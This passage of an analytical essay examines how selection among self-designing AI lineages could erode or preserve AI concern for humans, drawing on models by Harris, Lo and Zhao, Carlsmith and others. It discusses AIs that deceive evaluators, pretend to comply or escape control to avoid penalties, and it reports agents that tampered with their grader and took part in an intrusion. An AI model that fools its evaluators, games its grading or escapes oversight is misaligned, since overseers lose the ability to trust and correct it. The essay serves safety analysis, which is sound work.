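According to the essay, if competition does continue, it will be very hard to keep powerful AIs working for humans, because they would have to keep that aim through enormous changes while competing with AIs that have no such aim. The essay therefore suggests delaying advanced AI and trying to build successors whose own flourishing we would value. Competition would at least weed out AIs obsessed with something like paperclips. The essay offers a guess that a future run by the winners would be about 10 per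 cent as good as one in which humans stay in control. That figure is for the value of the whole future, so everyone now alive could die even if it is right.

### A tree of designs

Harris's model of self-designing AIs shows when continued selection would raise fitness. In standard biological models without mutation, average fitness rises as long as the variants differ in fitness. According to a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which follows from the Price equation, the rise in each generation equals the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. If half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next average is 2.5.

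AIs that redesign themselves can make huge changes in one generation, so this guarantee no longer holds. Harris represents the possible designs as an infinite tree. Each AI branches to the successors it might design, and each branch has a probability. Lineages never return to an earlier design. As before, humans set each design's fitness but don't control which successors an AI proposes.

Fitness can fall forever in this model if every AI designs a single successor slightly worse than itself. Selection then has no alternatives to act on, so the population deteriorates in every generation. This case is extreme, and one might expect a clever AI to avoid it, but AIs might also accept a temporary decline as a step towards a better design.

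In the long run, a design's success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation. If m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on are the lineage's average fitness in successive generations, the lineage exponent is

g = lim (m₀ × m₁ × … × mₛ₋₁)^(1/s) as s → ∞

whenever this limit exists. Suppose AI A has fitness 3 but designs poor successors, so that all its descendants have fitness 1.1. AI B and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. A's lineage is larger for three generations, but B's is larger from the fourth and about eight times as large after ten. The exponents are 1.1 and 1.5, and A's excellent start makes no difference to them.

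A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because whatever the descendant's line achieves also counts towards the ancestor's. It can be lower, and any line whose exponent falls below the original design's eventually shrinks to a negligible share. Benevolence would therefore spread in this model only if benevolent AIs tended to produce better successors over many generations. A kind AI that designed poor successors would be like A, even if it helped its users.

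Harris proves that average fitness converges to its highest reachable value under two assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

For example, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 10 and η is 10 per cent. Let the locked group be all locked copies with fitness above 9.5, and suppose some have fitness 9.8. These multiply by 9.8 in each generation. The rest of the population can multiply by at most 9.5, because an AI with fitness of 9.5 or less adds at most 9.5 offspring to it, and an unlocked AI with fitness 10 loses at least a tenth of its offspring to the locked group and so adds at most 9. The locked group must therefore take over. The same argument works for thresholds ever closer to 10, so average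 fitness approaches 10.

Under the weaker condition that each AI has a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, the population's long-run growth has a floor, but average fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

The proof puts no limit on how long convergence takes. If the copies with fitness 9.8 began as one in a million and everything else multiplied by 9.5, they would need about 440 generations to make up half the population. Convergence is also a kind of lock-in, because the population ends up consisting almost entirely of locked copies, which don't change. If the fittest designs didn't care about people, there would be hardly any new designs to change that.

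The theorem also gives more reason to worry about deception. In the version of the model where fooling evaluators adds to an AI's fitness, both ability and deception approach their highest reachable values. Deception doesn't fade as AIs become more capable, because total fitness can't reach its maximum while either trait is below its own. The result assumes that ability and deception pass to successors independently and that their effects on fitness add up. If evaluators caught deceptive AIs often enough for deception to reduce fitness, selection would favour honesty by the same mathematics.

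Even Harris's proposal to reward objective performance wouldn't stop AIs from cheating in other ways, for instance by exploiting a bug in the program that scores them.

The model leaves out much of what optimists rely on. AIs in it don't communicate, form coalitions or combine their code, so it can't represent Millidge's merged minds. Each design's fitness is also fixed, regardless of which other AIs are present, so punishing cheats can't lower their fitness. Humans might lose control of computing power after takeoff. The theorems would still apply if something else allocated it, as long as each design's fitness stayed the same, but fitness would probably change in a war or a market.

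### How soon AIs could agree to stop competing

In a LessWrong discussion, Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, emphasizes agreements between AIs. Tyre argues that natural selection is the default and that even humans haven't escaped it. Many people now choose to have few or no children, but people who want large families leave more descendants, so selection will eventually reassert itself unless we collectively decide otherwise. Tyre expects AIs, too, to vary in how much they care about humans and how cautious they are about building new AIs. Those that are best at seizing resources and build successors with the same ability will spread.

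AIs could stop this process if they became good enough at coordinating. They might check one another's code and hand decisions to a program they all trust, or merge their aims into one. Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never managed this, since it would be foolish to waste the universe's resources on a race that nobody wanted. But Tyre thinks a slight concern for humans could save us only if early AIs had it and reached an agreement before selection wore it away over many generations of AIs building AIs.

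An agreement to stop competing would preserve whatever selection had produced by then. People need it early if competition wears away concern for humans, but later if competition slowly builds benevolence. Optimists expect AIs to become very good at cooperating, but AIs that cooperate well with one another might end the competition before it has made them care about anyone else.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that selection would remove a slight concern for humans, even without an agreement. An AI that cares mostly about long-run power can do whatever it takes to keep that power, regardless of its other values. If it also wants to spare a millionth of its resources for people, it can compete as hard as any rival and be kind when doing so takes few resources. Even so, slight disadvantages can add up over enough generations.

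Greenblatt makes an exception for extreme competition in which AIs can't coordinate and protecting people takes a lot of resources. He gives the example of energy production that boils the oceans, so that humans could survive only in huge shelters. An AI that cared about people only a millionth or a billionth as much as it cared about everything else might not use the resources needed to shelter them.

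A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, around 6,000 times the power that humanity uses. If machines on Earth released that much heat as well, the surface would warm by about 50°C. A millionth of the machines' power, shared among eight billion people, would be about 15 watts each. A human body needs about 100 watts of food energy, so this wouldn't even feed people, let alone keep them cool. If the machines' power use started at humanity's present level and doubled every year, it would reach 120,000 terawatts in about 13 years. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before things went that far.

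Tyre answers that the earliest AIs may not be patient enough to behave as Greenblatt describes. An AI can succeed because its aims happen to suit the competition, or because it is far-sighted enough to pursue any aims effectively. Tyre expects early AIs to be somewhat short-sighted and inconsistent, as humans are, so selection would act more on their aims at first and more on their foresight later. The sooner patient AIs appear, the more concern for humans will survive.

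Another participant objects that planning for long-run power is useless to an agent that doesn't survive the short run. Greenblatt replies that a patient agent would see this and take care of short-run survival too. This reply is convincing if the two goals merely compete for attention, but less so if rivals move so fast that any AI that holds something back for later loses immediately.

Agreement among AIs could also harm humans. A further comment suggests that in a disorderly world, some AIs might keep a trace of kindness because nobody had bothered to remove it, whereas AIs that carefully reviewed and combined their aims might decide to remove it.

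### Whether good values can compete

Greenblatt's reply assumes that a kind AI can compete about as well as any other. Christiano describes a general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each as able as the AI to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99 per cent. The argument works only if humans have an equivalent of every strategy that the AI could use.

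In a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete, and argued that it may well not be able to. He thinks human workers eventually won't be able to compete with AI, but an AI could work on behalf of human values, much as a security guard protects children on behalf of their parents. Even if alignment were easy, though, the values we gave that AI might put it at a disadvantage.

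Carlsmith separates this problem from ordinary wasteful competition. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so both gain from an agreement they can trust. Better technology might make such agreements easier. But an agreement can't help if one side wants what the other is trying to prevent.

His main example is an AI that he compares to a locust, because it only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants to make paperclips needs to save some matter for them, so it would gladly agree with its rivals not to waste galaxies. A locust would turn down any offer to slow down, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. If burning galaxies does give an advantage, AIs that want to use them for anything else will fall behind.

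Good values might carry other disadvantages:

- A good agent may refuse to lie or steal when a rival would do so.
- The most competitive way to run an economy might involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would want to avoid.
- Biological humans are fragile, so an AI that protects them has an extra weakness to defend.
- An agent that worries about its values changing has to spend resources on keeping them stable.
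- Bad values might be easier to spread by persuasion.
- An agent that stops to consider whether it is making a mistake may lose to one that doesn't.

Some of these disadvantages are much easier to avoid than others. An AI could follow a few moral rules and stay competitive if other AIs punished liars. Protecting humans would remain a disadvantage because they are fragile. Selection could therefore reduce AIs' concern for people while leaving them honest and considerate towards one another.

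Carlsmith admits that the argument is slightly unfair to goodness, because he gets to choose the most dangerous rival from every possible set of values. Real rivals may have handicaps too, such as rules they won't break or weak dependants they want to protect. Competition might also never produce a pure locust, though Carlsmith thinks there is pressure in that direction, because an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that values it only as a means.

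The obvious remedy is to restrict competition. A government or an alliance of AIs could ban locust-like AIs, or limit reproduction, military build-up and the settlement of space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need many such restrictions, but he finds that frightening. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor could also become a tyranny or keep civilisation from ever improving. It would also have to foresee new threats and prevent selection among its own parts, which may not be possible. Bostrom proposes essentially the same remedy, which depends on the authority having good aims before it gains control.

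A world of locusts might still have some value. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks they might be conscious if consciousness comes with any sophisticated mind that can reflect on itself. Competition might also keep producing variety, as it does in nature. Carlsmith is less hopeful about love, because AIs that cooperate with useful partners may have no reason to be nice to the weak.

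### Attack and defence in space

How much a few locusts could destroy depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space. If attack is easier, even a peaceful civilisation has to keep growing and arming itself, in an arms race that would suit locusts. If defence is easier, a good civilisation can keep what it has without being as ruthless as its rivals.

One commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence is easier than attack at about 80 per cent, and therefore expects unrestricted competition with locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20 per cent. Distances in space are so large that attackers need a long time and a lot of energy to reach a target. A civilisation that arrived first could use a small share of its resources for defence and hold out against all but a much larger force. But the commenter adds that the most efficient structures in space might be enormous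 and unable to dodge, in which case defence would involve a hidden loss of efficiency, because defenders would have to use smaller and tougher ones.

There might also be weapons that no defence could stop. Physicists have considered the possibility of vacuum decay, in which empty space would change to a lower-energy state and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. The commenter guesses there is about a 40 per cent chance that a sufficiently advanced agent could trigger it. If so, an agent with very few resources could destroy everything, and a civilisation would need to police all of space to prevent it.

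Easy defence would make the race for territory more important, since whoever arrived first would usually stay. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would reach the Andromeda galaxy about 26,000 years before one travelling at 98 per cent. A civilisation that delayed its departure by a century to think about its values would arrive everywhere a century later, and might find that less thoughtful rivals had already settled there. After that, selection between regions would mostly stop, and each region would keep whatever values its first settlers had preserved.

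In his talk, Carlsmith deliberately focuses on the very long term and leaves open what happens in the next hundred years. Distance might protect one galaxy from another, but people alive during takeoff would share a planet with the AIs.

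## Whether cooperative AIs would have reason to benefit humans

Humans would be safer if powerful AIs needed them, but AIs could trade fairly and keep promises among themselves without needing anyone else. Millidge listed roughly equal power as one of the conditions for cooperative values, and humans wouldn't have that with a superintelligence. They would have to offer something the AIs wanted, or have some way to make the AIs worse off for neglecting them.

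### Butler's conjecture

The hope that machines will treat humans well because they depend on us predates computers. In June 1863, Samuel Butler, who later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He applied Darwin's theory to machines and predicted that they would replace humans as the dominant form of life, and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He still expected machines to treat people kindly, because the machines' existence would be "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals".

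The comparison with farm animals is not reassuring, because a farmer who depends on sheep has a reason to keep the flock going but not to let any particular sheep grow old. Butler noted that machines can't eat us, but they could still keep us as workers without caring what else we wanted.

Butler also doubted that the dependence would last. He wrote that the reproduction of machines would remain "always in our hands", then admitted a few lines later that machines might develop reproductive organs of their own, because people had an interest in giving them some. He ends the letter by urging readers to destroy every machine.

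Lo and Zhao (2026) turn Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They conclude that dependence can favour AIs that help people, but only if people direct their help specifically to those AIs.

### Why shared benefits are not enough

The individuals in the evolutionary model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of an AI model. Instances in the same lineage share a policy. In each AI generation, a "self-directed" instance puts all its resources into making more instances. An "aligned" instance gives up a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public health work. This definition of alignment is narrower than usual because it covers only what an AI does, not what it wants.

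Suppose aligned instances make people richer, and people respond by building more power stations and chip factories for all AIs. A self-directed lineage, which spends nothing on people, might then double in each generation instead of growing by half. An aligned lineage that spends a tenth of its resources on people would multiply by only 1.8. It would grow faster than it did before, but after 20 generations its size relative to the self-directed lineage would have fallen to about an eighth of what it was at the start.

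Mutual benefit therefore doesn't explain why AIs would keep helping humans. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) finds, in a simplified version of its model, that stronger reciprocal links between humans and AI raise the level at which both can coexist. But it treats the strength of those links as a parameter, and an AI lineage that contributed nothing to them could still outcompete one that did.

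### Helping people as insurance

An aligned lineage needs some advantage that its rivals don't share. According to Lo and Zhao, disasters that hit a whole lineage at once provide one. Instances of the same model share weights, data centres and suppliers, so a single fault could disable all of them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at the same time on one mathematics problem.

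In the model, a shared failure happens with probability p in each AI generation. Humans then restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed instance with probability 1 − s. When s is one half, humans don't distinguish between the two, and when s is 1, they never make a mistake. A lineage may also be able to restore its own instances, and a is this ability relative to that of humans.

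Growth compounds, so one disastrous generation can undo many good ones. Suppose c is 0.1 and p is 0.02, or one failure every 50 generations on average. Suppose also that people target perfectly, that AIs can't restore themselves, and that a restored instance leaves as many descendants as a self-directed one does in a normal generation. The table compares lineages after 49 normal generations and one failure.

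| Share of instances that are aligned | Final size, compared with a self-directed lineage that had no failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

The entirely self-directed lineage dies out because nobody restores it. The entirely aligned lineage survives the failure intact, but loses a tenth of its growth in each of the other 49 generations. A mixed lineage does best, even though no instance in the model plans for disasters or knows that its lineage is mixed.

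To find the best mixture in general, let f be the aligned share and let r = 2s − 1, the difference between the two chances of restoration. If humans offer only restoration, the average logarithm of a lineage's growth is, apart from a constant,

p ln(1 − s + a + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

The first term covers failures and the second covers normal generations. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the share that selection favours:

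f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/r)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises as failures become more frequent and falls as helping people takes more resources. The second term subtracts for human mistakes, because a self-directed instance that people restore in error gets the insurance without having helped people. The third term subtracts for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

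| Targeting accuracy, s | AI's relative ability to restore itself, a | Aligned share, with p = 0.02 and c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| 90% | about 0.063 | 0% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |

Modest human error thus removes most of the incentive, and the rest disappears once AIs have about a sixteenth of the human ability to restore them. Even if people never made mistakes, no aligned instances would remain once *a* reached about 0.2.

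Regular rewards work much better than rescue. Suppose people also reward instances in normal generations, with the same accuracy, and each reward is worth a fraction B of an instance's normal output. Selection then favours a fully aligned lineage whenever rB is at least c. With 90 per cent accuracy and c = 0.1, a reward worth one eighth of normal output meets this condition. But people could provide these rewards only while they controlled something AIs needed, such as chips or electricity. The rewards would also secure the AIs' service rather than their benevolence.

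The insurance also depends on copies of the same model behaving differently. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider a lineage whose instances all do the same thing in each generation. Such a lineage can't mix the two kinds of behaviour, so selection favours either full alignment or none. With the figures used above, selection would favour full alignment only if people restored the right instances at least 99.4 per cent of the time, even if the AIs couldn't restore themselves. This is a serious problem for the insurance argument, because copies with identical weights may well act alike.

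### How AIs could come to need people less

A lineage could protect itself from failures without relying on people, by spending the same resources on backup data centres or repair robots. When people target restoration with 90 per cent accuracy and helping takes a tenth of an instance's resources, each unit a lineage spends on people brings it eight units of restoration. If a unit spent on its own backups brought nine, selection would favour spending the whole protection budget on backups. The switch is abrupt in the model because a lineage gains nothing by dividing its budget between a better form of protection and a worse one.

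AIs could also become less dependent on people by becoming more numerous, even if none got better at repairing itself. Suppose a is 0.01, so that the favoured aligned share is 6.5 per cent. If the AI population grew more than sixfold while the total amount of repair people could do stayed the same, there would be too little human help per instance to be worth earning, and the share would fall to zero.

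The loss becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help. If it can't, failures eventually shrink the population, each instance gets more human attention, and alignment can become worthwhile again. Dilution matters only for scarce help, such as engineers' time or replacement chips, and not for software patches, which can repair a million instances as easily as one.

Faster AI generations would reduce the incentive further. Suppose a shared failure happens once every 50 years on average. With generations of one year, p is 0.02, and people who target perfectly can sustain an aligned share of 20 per cent. If generations shortened to a month and helping still used a tenth of the resources in each generation, p would fall to about 0.0017 and the share to 1.7 per cent. Lo and Zhao note that their limit depends on the length of a generation, though they don't work through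 this case.

Takeoff would probably bring better self-repair, many more AIs and faster generations all at once. Selection, like the reciprocity that Hendrycks discusses, would therefore protect people less as AIs grew stronger and people needed more protection.

### Free-riding among humans

People have to check what AIs do before they can restore the right ones. Checking takes effort, but if it makes AIs more helpful, people who never check benefit too. In the model, careful people accurately choose which AIs to restore, while careless people restore aligned and self-directed instances equally often. Both types pass their habits on to their children. If everyone shares the benefits equally, careful people have fewer descendants and gradually disappear.

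AIs could lose their incentive long before that. Suppose the failure rate and cost are the same as before, careful people are right 90 per cent of the time, and AIs can't restore themselves. Selection would then not favour any aligned instances unless more than about 89 per cent of people were careful. If careful people keep some of the benefits for themselves, carefulness can spread, but only once enough people are already careful, because otherwise there is no AI help to benefit from.

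A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so natural selection among humans is too slow to matter much during takeoff. But the same incentive could affect companies within months. A cloud provider that restored whichever customer paid most would save the cost of checking how that customer's AIs had treated people. Governments could change this by requiring checks or paying for them, as they do with other public goods, but the model leaves out such institutions.

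To restrain AI, people also need skills and equipment that work without it. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao treat this independence as humans' insurance against AI failure. The share of independent people that selection favours equals the chance of an AI failure in a human generation divided by the fraction of reproductive success a person loses by staying independent. If that chance is 3 per cent and independence reduces a person's reproductive success by 30 per cent, the share is 10 per cent. If AI became more reliable, AIs would therefore have less need of human rescuers, and humans would have less reason to stay independent.

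### When some help is not enough

Selection might preserve some helpful behaviour without preserving enough for people to survive. The model gives the human growth rate as

g + L[fb − (1 − f)h]

where g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit from aligned activity and h is the harm from self-directed activity. L is the influence of AI, which increases with the number of AIs per person. If L can grow without limit, AI activity must do more good than harm overall, so f has to exceed h/(b + h).

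With an aligned share of 20 per cent, each instance of aligned activity would have to do more than four times as much good as each instance of self-directed activity did harm. With a share of 1.6 per cent, it would have to do about 60 times as much. If the share stays too low and the AI population can outgrow humans without human help, the human population eventually falls to zero.

Butler's conjecture is more plausible if AIs cannot restore themselves at all. As the human population falls, fewer people are available to repair AIs, so the next failure destroys more of them. With fewer AIs, the harm to humans decreases and the population can recover. Under the model's assumptions, AIs this dependent can't drive humanity to extinction, even if few of them are aligned. But many people could still die before the population recovers.

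Chance matters more when AIs can restore themselves but still gain from human help. Lo and Zhao ran simulations in which a larger human population could offer each AI more help. Two runs began with the same populations. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed the AIs. The human population grew, its help became more valuable, and the aligned share rose above the 32 per cent needed for survival. In the other, with only one failure, the AI population grew faster and humans declined towards zero. Humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

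Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of failure rates, costs, targeting accuracy and required shares to see how often selection would favour enough alignment. They assumed that AIs couldn't restore themselves and that people offered only rescue. The favoured share met the required share in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. Adding a regular reward worth 20 per cent of normal output raised this to 36.4 per cent. With no reward but more favourable ranges for all four quantities, it was 99.7 per cent.

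The ranges are illustrative, so these figures are not probabilities of human survival. For example, nobody has a record of AI failures from which to estimate p. The sweep does show that rescue alone works only when several conditions hold at once.

The model's other assumptions could make its predictions too optimistic or too pessimistic. It usually assumes that AI populations move immediately to the mixture that selection favours, and it stipulates the effects of AI on human numbers instead of deriving them from an economy. Its AIs also don't think ahead. A real AI that expected to need repairs might help people before selection favoured doing so, but it might also find it easier to deceive the people who decide which AIs to repair.

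### Penalties, and what happens when they end

At present people don't have to rely on rewards, because they can refuse to deploy or copy an AI that behaves badly. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that reduces the growth of any instance evaluators judge to be self-directed. AIs can respond in four ways: ignore the penalty, comply, pretend to comply, or escape and reproduce outside human control. Suppose evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of instances, and complying reduces growth by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent.

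| Penalty | Ignore | Comply | Pretend | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

The table shows growth relative to an AI that faces no penalty or cost, with the highest figure in each row in bold. Compliant AIs grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty isn't worth avoiding. A stronger one greatly harms compliant AIs that evaluators misjudge, while AIs that pretend or escape avoid it completely.

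If pretending to help takes less effort than helping, no penalty makes complying an AI's best option. This may be common for services that are hard to check, such as advice whose quality becomes clear only years later. AIs already try both to pretend and to escape. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, about 1,200 OpenAI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

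Suppose penalties make AIs aligned, and people later lose control. If people then restore all AIs equally often, alignment puts an instance at a disadvantage and brings no extra benefit in return. If the disadvantage is 10 per cent per generation, a fully aligned lineage halves in size relative to a self-directed one in about seven generations. That is less than two years with generations of three months, or about seven years with generations of one year.

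Alignment lasts much longer if people can still direct their help accurately. In simulations of three such cases, the average aligned share was at least 87 per cent during the first 50 AI generations after control ended, although its long-run level under selection was only 20 to 48 per cent. The median time to approach that level was between 600 and 2,200 generations. Less aligned types took over slowly, in part because the earlier penalties had made them rare.

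If each generation lasted three months, 600 generations would take 150 years, long enough to protect everyone alive when control ended. If each lasted an hour, 600 would take 25 days. The delay supports the align-first view's emphasis on getting AIs right before takeoff, but it means good behaviour in the early years would be weak evidence of where selection was heading. The simulations also assumed that AIs couldn't restore themselves, which becomes less plausible as they grow more capable.

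### What people could still offer

Humans might keep some bargaining power through the law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that, under present law, humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AIs some of the private-law rights that corporations have, including the right to make contracts and own property. An AI that could keep what it earned would have more to lose from a war.

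But contracts are worth little to people who have nothing to sell. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the writer Guive Assadi describes a future in which AIs do nearly all the work and people live off land and companies they own. People wouldn't have to be useful, as long as the AIs respected their property.

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that even an AI obsessed with paperclips might have reason to benefit humans. If there are many AIs and none can win a revolution alone, each needs rules that protect its own property, and the existing rules already protect people too. Assadi acknowledges that this works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to different rules, such as ones that protect property only for agents with superhuman powers of coordination.

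Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could easily draw such a line. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they point out that humans have property law but never applied it to dodos. The comparison is slightly unfair, because dodos never owned shares or had contracts with humans. AIs would have a reason to hesitate before taking what people already own, since an AI that helped to do so might worry that its own property would be next. But the more land and energy people owned, the more AIs would gain by excluding them from property law. AIs that could read one another's code might also be able to promise each other convincingly that only humans would lose their property.

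Shifts in power make any such bargain harder to keep. An AI that needs human cooperation today may sincerely accept terms that it will have no reason to honour in five years. Legal rights could therefore make the early part of takeoff safer, while people still run courts and power stations, but they would not ensure that AIs respect the same rights later.

### Becoming one individual

Lo and Zhao treat humans and AIs as separate populations, so one can grow while the other dies out. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that the two might instead become a single evolutionary individual. They compare this to the origin of complex cells, when two ancient microbes joined and began to reproduce as one. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans could provide reproduction and energy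 while AI served as the informational hub.

A passage reproduced in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) describes an AI system that spreads throughout society, advises people and learns from them, but doesn't copy itself. Unlike in Lo and Zhao's scenario of competing lineages, there would be no rival lineages to undercut one that helped people. However, Rainey later argued that such a system could only prepare the way for a true human–AI individual, because the combination of humans and AI wouldn't itself reproduce.

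A laboratory experiment in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* shows how selection on a partnership can protect the weaker partner. Researchers grew communities of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells, where the green bacteria grew faster. Every two days they discarded half the communities and used samples from the rest to start new ones. When they chose at random which communities to keep, green had completely replaced red after 35 rounds, but when they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both colours survived.

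Humans would be like the red bacteria, which persisted because each community's survival depended on keeping them. The researchers chose to let mixed communities survive, and some authority would have to impose a similar condition on humans and AIs. Rainey suggests a law requiring everyone to have a personal AI and to pass a copy of its contents on to their children. He worries that governments or religious groups could then manipulate what each generation inherited.

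Selection on families would also be very slow, because each round would take a human generation. Rainey describes a process that could be faster, in which companies store their routines and knowledge in AI systems. A successful company could copy its AI to a new site and recruit people there, creating an offspring company that resembled its parent. Competition between such companies might give AIs a reason to have human staff, but it would favour staff who did what the AI told them. It would also stop protecting people once companies without human staff did better.

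Even a lasting merger might leave humans in a poor position. One of the two microbes that formed complex cells became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. It has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar role, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, and says that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg both find it hard to predict whether such a merger would be beneficial, and want people to steer it so that it preserves human agency.

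A person might mind being part of a larger evolutionary individual, though a mitochondrion presumably doesn't. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that an evolutionary individual need not be a single mind. People could therefore be parts of a successful human–AI individual and still have wishes of their own. Selection would favour those wishes only when they helped the whole to reproduce.

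## Why intelligence may be selected long before wisdom

An AI that writes better software has an advantage in every generation, because customers always need software. An AI that keeps spare capacity for emergencies, or honours an agreement when breaking it would be profitable, may not benefit for decades. If takeoff comes before then, AIs could become extremely capable while most still lack restraint and foresight.

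### How fast an advantage spreads

A type's log growth is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies in one generation. Suppose one type's log growth is higher than another's by d. The odds of the first type, meaning its numbers divided by the other's, then multiply by e^d in every generation. If the first type starts as 1 in 1,000 of the population, its odds are 1 to 999, and it makes up half the population when its odds reach 1. This takes

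t = ln(999)/d ≈ 6.9/d generations

The table converts this to calendar time. The last column imagines AIs that redesign themselves every hour.

| Advantage, d | Generations | Three months each | One year each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 17 years | 69 years | 3 days |
| 0.01 | 690 | 170 years | 690 years | 29 days |
| 0.001 | 6,900 | 1,700 years | 6,900 years | 9 months |

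How long a type takes to become common depends much less on its starting share than on the size of its advantage. A type that starts as one in a million takes only twice as long as one that starts as one in a thousand, but a type with a tenth of the advantage takes ten times as long.

Skill can easily bring a large advantage because buyers constantly compare AIs and switch to better ones. The advantage of wisdom is an average over many ordinary generations and a few terrible ones, so it can be tiny or negative even if wisdom is enormously valuable in the terrible generations.

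### A wise trait and a rare disaster

Suppose a "wise" type of AI spends resources on backups and safety checks. It grows 5 per cent less than its rivals in a normal generation but survives disasters better. If a disaster strikes in 2 per cent of generations, the average wait for one is 50 generations. That is about 12 years if a generation lasts three months, or 50 years if it lasts one year.

After 50 normal generations, the wise type's odds are 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of what they were at the start. A population that began half wise would then be only 7 per cent wise. The wait for a disaster could also be much longer than average, with a 13 per cent chance of 100 generations without one. That would reduce the odds to 0.6 per cent of their starting value.

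To win in the long run, the wise type has to gain enough in disasters to make up for all the normal generations. If it survives a disaster R times as well as its rivals, this requires

0.02 ln R + 0.98 ln 0.95 > 0

so R must be more than about 12. A disaster that destroyed 80 per cent of the careless AIs and none of the wise ones would give an R of only 5. If all disasters were like that, carelessness would still win.

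Even if a wise type eventually wins, it may take a very long time to spread. With an R of 20, its average advantage is about 0.01 per generation. At that pace, it would need about 720 generations to grow from 1 in 1,000 to half the population, or 180 years if each generation lasts three months. People would have to survive about 14 disasters in that time.

Shorter generations speed up selection for skill but don't make most disasters come sooner. Suppose a disaster happens every 50 years on average and AI generations last a month. If caution still reduced growth by 5 per cent in each generation, the wise type's odds would fall to less than a trillionth of their starting value in 50 years. If caution instead reduced growth by 5 per cent a year, however long a generation lasted, the odds would fall only to 8 per cent of their starting value, as before. Some disasters might become more frequent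 as AIs sped up, however, such as faults that spread from one AI to another.

### When disasters favour caution

*Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* (Haaland and Botero, 2019) studies the same problem in animals by simulating birds that nest in reeds beside a river. Low nests are safer from predators, but floods destroy them. Nests just above the flood level survive, but predators take about 40 per cent of the chicks.

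Each simulated population began with 5,000 birds and evolved for 2,000 generations. The birds evolved to nest high when floods were frequent, floods hit the whole population, and each bird bred only a few times in its life. They usually evolved to nest low when floods hit only part of the population or when birds could breed many times, because successful nests made up for the flooded ones.

When floods came only once in 20 years on average and birds bred only once or twice, low nesters often replaced high nesters during the long gaps between floods. The next floods then drove many of these populations to extinction.

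A similar pattern would hold for AIs. A fire at one data centre does little to favour caution if careless AIs elsewhere keep growing. Selection strongly favours caution only if a disaster removes nearly all the careless AIs at once, but people would be less likely to survive a disaster on that scale.

The wise type might also disappear before it is needed. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* finds that selection in a finite population may be too weak to produce the best response to conditions that organisms rarely meet. Suppose 10 of 10,000 AIs are wise. With a 5 per cent disadvantage, fewer than one would remain on average after 50 normal generations, so there may be none left for selection to favour when a disaster comes.

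However, abilities that organisms rarely use don't always disappear. *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* describes simulations of a genetic switch that turns a trait on only when it is useful. Switches needed only once in 1,000 generations stayed largely intact and even became more robust against mutations, while mutations quickly ruined switches that were never needed.

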